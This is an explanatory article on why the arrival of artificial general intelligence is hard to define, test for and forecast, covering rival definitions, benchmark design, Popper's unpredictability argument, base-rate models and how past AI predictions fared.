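# Why it is hard to predict the path to artificial general intelligence and hard to choose a test for it

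## What AGI means, and what a forecast or a test must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with a breadth of ability comparable to a human's. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built for, or good at, one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Several companies have made AGI their goal, and investors have put enormous sums behind it, but there is no universally accepted definition. In September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

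People therefore disagree about when AGI will come, and also about what result would show that it has. Both disagreements start with the word.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

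The term spread from a second coinage. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The editors had already considered "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of a program as good as the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

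In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the new term AGI appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to building game-playing programs and other specialized systems. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone with more limited aims. She points out that some of that "narrow" work later helped advance the whole field.

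### Generality is separate from level of performance

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, shows that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, so a system can be high on one and low on the other. One of Musser's examples is a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic better than any human but can do nothing else. The other is the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a user typed.

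Everyday usage tends to merge them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean artificial superintelligence, a machine more capable than any human, or something about consciousness. Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale and concedes that no real system will ever be completely general. Level of ability and generality are therefore both matters of degree, and anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to draw a line on each.

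### What different definitions count as the achievement

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI into six groups by what each one counts as achieving it. The grouping is one author's choice, and some definitions fit more than one group, but it separates proposals that sound alike and measure different things.

The most familiar definitions of AGI are based on task performance. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine earlier formulations, note that this leaves open which tasks and which people. Someone claiming success can choose both to suit the claim, which Aguilera Briones considers the decisive weakness of all such definitions. There is still a fair practical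 case for defining AGI this way. If a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid cognitive jobs, demanding further proof of generality starts to seem metaphysical. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further, arguing in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGI because of the range of topics, languages and tasks they could handle. Morris and colleagues reply that range is not enough if the system is unreliable at the tasks it attempts.

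Some definitions of AGI are based on whether machines can replace workers. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than humans at most work with economic value. Most task-based definitions don't require autonomy, as this one does, and economic value provides a possible measure. But Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. They also note that a system could be capable of a job but never be given it, for legal or social reasons. Anyone using the definition must therefore decide whether machines have to actually replace workers or only be able to. Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet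 OpenAI's definition many years before they meet this one. OpenAI's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Morris and colleagues prefer a scale to a single threshold for AGI. They rate systems on two axes, performance and generality. The table gives the levels, with examples they chose in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
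|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none in 2023 |
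| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none in 2023 |

"Levels of AGI" places the calculator, which it does not count as AI, at level 0. Its example of a superhuman narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. To earn a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better on some. It must also be able to learn new skills. Physical skills add to its generality but are not required.

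The scale shows how far apart the other definitions are. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging, Legg's at Competent and the OpenAI Charter's at Virtuoso. They do not say which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks" or what share of them a system must master, and they leave it to others to build a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule).

Another approach replaces the single rating with a profile of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and compares a system with a sample of people on each. A profile shows weaknesses that an average would hide. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can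 do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a related proposal in 2025, using a well-educated adult as the standard.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, instead measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before. On this view, a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how much practice and data went into it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar complaint about today's models in Musser's article, saying that a truly intelligent system would not have to devour the entire internet first. In the book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited, general intelligence already included learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created.

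Finally, some people decline to set a threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer saw AGI as a moment in time. Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing, as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Critics decline for different reasons. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the organisations trying to build it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in humans either. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, a test cannot measure general intelligence as a single quantity, but it could still count the tasks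 or jobs that a machine can do.

### What a forecast has to state

"AGI is coming soon" cannot turn out wrong. To make it a forecast, someone has to say what event they expect and when, and write down the rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether it has happened.

The simplest forecast names a single year, but it is also the most easily wrong. A forecaster can instead give a probability distribution, such as a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040, which leaves a 50 percent chance that it comes later or never. A distribution shows the forecaster's uncertainty better but is harder to check. If AGI arrives in 2029, the forecaster may have been mistaken, or an event with a 10 percent chance may have occurred. Weather forecasters can show over thousands of days that it rains about 10 percent of the time when they forecast a 10 percent chance. The first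 AGI will arrive at most once, so evidence of a forecaster's skill has to come from other questions.

Forecasters should also state what route to AGI they assume. One may suppose that present methods will keep improving as companies add computing power, while another may think AGI first requires a new discovery. News of a chip shortage should change the first forecast a good deal and the second much less. Readers can only judge how much such news matters if they know which route the forecaster assumed.

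### What a test has to state

A test of AGI needs an operationalisation, a measurable stand-in for the concept. Its designers have at least five things to settle:

- The ability they mean to measure. Reasoning, learning speed and usefulness at work are different targets.
- The tasks. Burnell and colleagues want many tasks in varied formats, kept private so that the answers cannot leak into a system's training data, a problem known as contamination.
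- The reference population, meaning the humans with whom they compare the system. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge English writing only against people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system that drafts contracts better than the median adult may still be worse than the median lawyer.
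- The pass mark. Morris and colleagues expect it to be a very high share of the tasks but probably less than all of them, since individual people are also uneven and nobody denies them general intelligence on that account.
- The conditions, such as time, instructions and tools. These include the harness, the software around a model that sets its memory, its tools and what it sees. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, harness included, and admit an awkward result: it is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

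Even a fully specified test can give the wrong answer. A condition is necessary if every AGI must meet it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is an AGI. Several of the definitions above make learning new skills necessary. Beating the world chess champion is not sufficient, as Deep Blue showed. Most proposed tests are better at showing that a system is not an AGI than at showing that it is. Morris and colleagues say that failing several tasks that people can typically do is enough to deny a system a given level. Granting the level requires a broad set of tasks that testers keep adding to, and even then the system could have a failure they didn't test for. They accept that risk because they think that, past some point, the remaining failures would be too unusual to matter in practice.

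A false positive is a pass by a system that lacks general intelligence, for example one that passes a bar exam because it has memorised the answers. A false negative is a failure by a system that has general intelligence, for example one that fails a cooking test because it has no arms. Which error is worse depends on the test's purpose. A regulator who wants early warning of danger can tolerate some false positives, as Aguilera Briones notes, but two companies whose contract depends on the result cannot.

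Many of these errors stem from a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A reading test that people can pass without reading the passage has little construct validity. The problem is worse for AI because testers often use exams designed for humans. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test. Mitchell objects that this may not be true of a machine that passes.

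### Why the two problems depend on each other

Nobody can score a dated forecast of AGI until someone has chosen a test. Suppose that someone had predicted in 2010 that AGI would arrive in 2023. The prediction was exactly right by the standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but wrong if AGI means the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, who looked at the same language models and judged that no public system had reached it. They consider that level the best match for many existing definitions. Aguilera Briones found a similar split when applying the six groups of definitions to a claim about more recent systems.

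Forecasters can make a prediction that will prove clearly right or wrong by choosing something narrower, such as a particular score on a particular benchmark. But it will still be uncertain whether the benchmark measures general intelligence.

A test of partial progress also depends on a theory of how a machine could reach AGI, because its designers must decide which early achievements lead towards the rest. Only a test that covered nearly everything people can do would need no such theory. Agüera y Arcas suspects that language is one of these early achievements, and argues that broader capacity follows once a machine masters it. If he is right, gains on language tasks are good evidence that AGI is getting closer. In humans, however, language is a distinct faculty, and people who lose it to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Morris and colleagues allow that some routes to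 AGI may require a body, because a machine might need to act in the physical world to learn enough about it. Someone who believed that would follow progress in robotics, and might think that the methods behind years of rising scores on written tests will stop short of AGI.

Even if researchers agreed on the stages leading to AGI, they would not know how long those stages will take. Morris and colleagues define a scale of levels and warn that systems may move through them at an uneven pace, and that the ability to learn new skills could speed up all later progress. When a system is halfway up the scale, most of the time needed to reach the top might still remain, or very little.

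## Arguments that the course of research cannot be predicted

The time left before AGI depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and some people conclude that nobody can estimate it. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was writing about history in general, but his argument also applies to forecasts of AGI.

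### Popper's argument

Popper used the word "historicism" for theories that claim to predict the course of history from laws or patterns, such as Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's refutation in five steps. The first three carry the argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
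2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that a theory of history comparable to theoretical physics is impossible, and that historicism fails.

The first premise is easy to accept. New knowledge such as antibiotics changed history, and AGI would also be a product of new knowledge. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper as saying that he has ruled out predicting developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. This exception hardly helps with predicting AGI, which depends on new knowledge more than almost any other event people try to forecast.

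Popper found the second premise convincing in itself. A physicist who could state the next decade's theory today would already have it, so it would not be the next decade's theory. He also said he had a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the informal version is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet, then nobody knows it, but someone may still correctly predict what scientists will come to accept. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a television set. Popper's formal proof is also about predicting results, which is harder than estimating how likely someone is to reach them by a given date.

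The third step is weaker than it seems. McDonough illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee later improvements in farming. But someone who expected harvests to keep growing would have predicted better than Malthus without foreseeing any of those improvements. Mises Wire adds that people could know some important developments in advance even if they cannot know all of them.

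Popper's argument is therefore much weaker against estimating a rate of progress or a probability for a date than against describing a discovery in advance. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, makes a similar distinction for social systems. Social scientists may be able to predict roughly how an organisation will develop, with a certain probability, though nobody expects them to predict exactly what it will do on a given day. Lohse examines three arguments that social systems are unpredictable in principle and rejects all of them.

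Popper's argument holds only in a practical sense: forecasters cannot list the discoveries still missing and add up the time each will take. Most of them have instead relied on the judgement of experts for a date.

### When expert judgement is reliable

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) combines findings by the psychologists James Shanteau (1992) and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) into a list of conditions that affect how well experts perform. Experts tend to do well when the task repeats, when what they are judging doesn't change, and when they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. They tend to do badly on unique problems where they can rely only on their own impressions. The most important condition is feedback, preferably immediate, but someone who predicts in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2050 may get none before retiring.

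Armstrong and Sotala use the term "AI timelines" for predictions of when AGI will arrive. They found only one condition clearly in favour of such predictions, which is that people expect them to contain errors. Almost everything else counts against them, and the two researchers found no sign in a set of 95 past predictions that experts did better than non-experts. This is a reason to put much wider margins on the dates experts give, but it does not suggest that AGI is nearer or further off than they say.

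Experts can improve their forecasts by dividing the problem up, making interim predictions that can soon be checked, or writing down their criteria as a simple model and using it to make the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala cite research in which such models often outperformed the experts who supplied the criteria. A forecast of next year's score on a particular benchmark also meets more of the conditions than a forecast of AGI does, but success at forecasting benchmark scores is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting AGI.

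Their paper also has a scheme for sorting predictions, first by what they assert:

- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, as when Alan Turing predicted how well machines would imitate people in conversation by 2000.
- Scenarios say what will follow if something happens, for example that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans say that a particular method would succeed if someone tried it, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
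- Issues and metastatements are about obstacles or about the whole field, and include claims that AI is impossible.

The second part of the scheme covers how people make predictions. They may use a causal model, extrapolate a trend without knowing its causes, or take the "outside view", treating AI as one of a class of similar cases. They may also rely on philosophical argument or on the authority of experts or non-experts. Many predictions mix these methods. For example, the common prediction that AGI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power combines a trend extrapolation with a judgement that processing power is all that is missing.

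Armstrong and Sotala describe that judgement as a choice between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Video games, for example, usually come out reasonably close to their announced dates, even though making them takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and that mathematicians proved with the help of AI only in November 2026. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and with the Riemann hypothesis they at least knew exactly what they were trying to prove. If AGI needs new insights, nobody can even state what they are. A forecaster who treats AGI as grind therefore has to show that it needs no such insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many had not done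 so.

### Whether there will be an agreed sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, argues that there will be no clear signs of AGI even shortly before it arrives. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that people in groups are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no comparable event for AGI. There may be signs that it is close, but he thinks people will always be able to argue about what they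 mean.

He argues from history that inventions have looked distant even to their inventors. In 1901, two years before the first powered aeroplane flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both cases were picked because the inventors were wrong, so they cannot show how often this happens. But they do show that not seeing how to do something can feel the same two years before success as it does fifty years before. Predicting the date is even harder for everyone else, because it depends on what the leading group knows, and most experts are not in that group.

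At a conference where a panel had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems scored 50 to 60 percent, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90 percent within two years. Within months a new paper reported about 70 percent, which did not refute the prediction but was much closer to 80 percent. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should find the two-year question easy.

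Yudkowsky also doubts that any single achievement will serve as a sign that AGI is close, because the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess, researchers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than many had supposed. An AI safety FAQ, *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, lists other signs that people once proposed, including winning at Go, making art and driving cars. AI systems have since done all of these, but people still did not agree that AGI was close. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra goes further than Yudkowsky predicted, since people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

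Grace (2021) agrees with about half of his essay but doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. Grace argues that concern usually builds in steps, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Worry about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA grew this way, without a single decisive event. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Grace's essay appeared as *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that people seldom coordinate well before a disaster, citing COVID-19 and Chernobyl.

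That exchange is mainly about whether people will act in time, but Yudkowsky and Grace also disagree about the evidence, which matters more for forecasting. Yudkowsky expects that after each breakthrough, researchers will be about as unsure how many more they need as they were before it. Grace expects the evidence to keep changing until AGI arrives, in which case forecasts could gradually improve.

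A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes uncertainty from error with the example of a twenty-sided die rolled until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls remaining is twenty. Someone who gives that estimate just before the 1 comes up has not made a mistake. If AGI is like this, forecasters will get no warning, but they can still give correct probabilities throughout.

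### Forecasting progress without knowing the discoveries

The falling costs of technologies give the best evidence that progress can be predictable when discoveries are not. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, who compared such rules and reported that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. Their measure of error, the square root of the logarithmic error, typically grew by 2.5 percent for each year of the forecast.

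Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock. They tested the model on 53 technologies by "hindcasting", making forecasts from the earlier part of each record and checking them against the later part. After adjusting for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, they found that the errors followed nearly the same distribution across technologies.

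The simplest version of the model, in which the shocks are independent, shows why the errors grow. If a forecaster estimates the average change from *m* past years, and the shocks have variance *K*², then the variance of the error *t* years ahead is

*K*² (*t* + *t*²/*m*).

Forecast errors come from future shocks and from misjudging the average yearly change, a mistake that repeats every year. With five years of data, the expected squared error is proportional to 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast, so the typical error is five times as large over ten years. A forecaster can know this in advance without knowing what engineers will invent.

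*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. When one law is badly wrong, the other probably is too, so agreement between them does not confirm that either is right.

A forecast that extends a trend also needs a reason to expect the trend to continue. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law does well on this test, since it seems to need little more than a lasting technological civilisation and perhaps a free market. Robin Hanson's forecast of an AI revolution does worse. He based it on the intervals between earlier transformations such as farming and industry, and those transformations could easily have come at other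 times, for example if Europe had had less coal.

Cost curves are more fundamentally limited for AGI because they apply only to things that already exist and have a price. They can help forecast the cost of computing power, but forecasters must still judge how much computing power AGI needs and whether computing power alone is enough.

### A base-rate calculation

Another method needs no theory of how AGI will work. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from how long people have tried to build AGI without success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each year without success is evidence that this chance is low.

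In a simple version of the model, the forecaster first chooses the chance of success in the first year, say 1 in *k*. The chance that the first *N* years all fail is then (*k* − 1)/(*N* + *k* − 1). It follows that after *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1).

Setting *k* to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely at first. If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures. The chance of AGI in the following ten years is then 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or about 12 percent. The table shows the same calculation for two other start dates and for a much lower first-year chance.

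| Start of the count | Failures by the end of 2026 | Chance by the end of 2036, if the first-year chance was 1 in 2 | Same, if it was 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843, Ada Lovelace's notes on a general-purpose computer | 183 | 5% | 3% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% | 6% |
| 2012, the breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition | 14 | 40% | 8% |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1843 to 2012 raises the estimated probability of AGI almost eightfold. But the rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year, which hardly anyone would now accept. If the first-year chance is set at 1 in 100, the start date matters much less, because a few decades of failure barely change the forecaster's estimate. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave anything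 from 1 to 18 percent.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's guide, calls the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could give a probability to. The first-year chance is indeed a judgement, and the bottom row of the table shows how much can depend on it. But the method makes that judgement explicit, so people who disagree can see which number they disagree about.

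The assumption of a constant chance is harder to defend. In 2012 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 153 years, and Laplace's rule would have given it about an 8 percent chance of being settled by 2026. It was settled, which is not very surprising for an 8 percent event, but the mathematicians who settled it used a tool that their predecessors had lacked. A count of past years contains no information about such a change. Davidson partly allows for this by also counting trials in researcher-years or computing power, so that a year of greater effort contains more trials. If the next decade held as many trials as the whole past, Laplace's rule would put the chance of AGI in that decade at about 50 percent.

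## How past forecasts turned out

People have predicted human-level AI since the field began, and many of their dates have passed. The best-known early predictions were far too optimistic. In the 2020s, forecasters more often underestimated than overestimated what AI systems would be able to do within a few years.

### Early optimists

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth workshop to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if ten carefully chosen scientists spent a summer working on them. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers had worked with computers and had divided the problem sensibly.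 Machines already did calculations that had once taken highly skilled people, so it was reasonable to expect them to soon do something that seemed as easy as understanding a sentence. It took more than sixty years for machines to understand sentences.

Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty (Muehlhauser 2016). In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often cite the 1965 reprint, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985, but no machine came close by either date. Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate the hype in this prediction, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine could also do, so Simon was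 still wrong about what machines would be capable of.

Minsky was 33 when he said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which also proved wrong. His most notorious prediction, which he may never have made, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky vehemently denied it and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Darrach's article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a Stanford robot as almost ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The 1967 prediction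 is therefore better evidence of Minsky's optimism.

Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed his forecast back by sixteen years. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines would bring an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human around 1994, give or take ten years.

### Early sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He had noticed that AI researchers repeatedly had an early success, made grand claims, met unexpected difficulties and were disappointed. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way, because human language is ambiguous without context and people recognise objects by unconscious processes that nobody knew how to program. Muehlhauser and Armstrong et al. both conclude that Dreyfus was largely right,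 and for the right reasons, although he had no background in AI.

Dreyfus went wrong when he treated these difficulties as a limit on AI. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. Muehlhauser points out that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Armstrong and colleagues, however, read the report as saying that AI progress was bounded. On either reading, the report was a good guide to the next few decades but a poor one after that.

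Shannon was also more cautious than Simon and Minsky. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, though they run on digital chips. He gave no date, but in 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future".

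### What computer scientists thought in 1972

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the median answer as 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys.

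Anyone who expected human-level AI by 1992 was wrong. The median forecast of 2022 is harder to judge because people disagree about whether the language models of 2023 were already AGI.

The poll differs from the famous quotations partly because of a selection effect. A researcher who expects AGI soon has a reason to say so in public, and journalists have a reason to quote it. Someone who expects it in eighty years will probably not bring it up unless a pollster asks. Most early publications on AI give no timetable. Grace counts 63 answers in Michie's poll, but only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in a widely used collection. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because the respondents had seen sixteen years of slow progress since Dartmouth and some may have been more optimistic in 1956.

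### The 95 predictions and a spreadsheet error

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the collection by searching the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. They found 257 predictions about AI, and Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI in their 2012 study. To compare these predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer when a source reported several experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the data cover somewhat different events.

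About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts in that range, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

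Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but did have one for predictions based on "expert authority", and exactly 62 entries carried that label. The label seems to have covered experts who gave an opinion without reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

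Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. People working on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table cannot show which group is more accurate, since most of the predicted dates had not arrived. After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely and, except among the "others", still cluster at 10 to 25 years.

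Critics often treat the cluster as a sign of bias, because a date twenty years away is near enough to attract interest but far enough off that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. They may be right, but people would also keep predicting the same wait if AGI had a roughly constant chance of arriving each year, like the chance of rolling a six. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. By 2012, a prediction could have failed only if it was old or had a short deadline, so the 15 failures could not include any very long waits.

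The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in a cleaned-up version of it came from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, although AI had a commercial boom in the 1980s, mainly in narrow "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions. The common belief that AI researchers have promised human-level AI in twenty years ever since Dartmouth is therefore wrong for much of the period.

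### Forecasts with scores

Forecasts are easier to judge when their outcomes are already known. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. The volunteers rated statements true or weakly true 42 percent of the time and false or weakly false 46 percent of the time, and could not classify the rest. Kurzweil, reviewing his own predictions, counted 102 of 108 correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another. The volunteers' figure of 42 percent is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but the gap between their figure and his shows why someone other than the forecaster should do the scoring.

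In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through a platform called Hypermind and competed for prizes. These were the results after the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
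| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals, and progress on the altered images was slower than they expected. The large error on MATH was partly due to timing, because Google published its record score on the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the best score was about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have been slightly too high.

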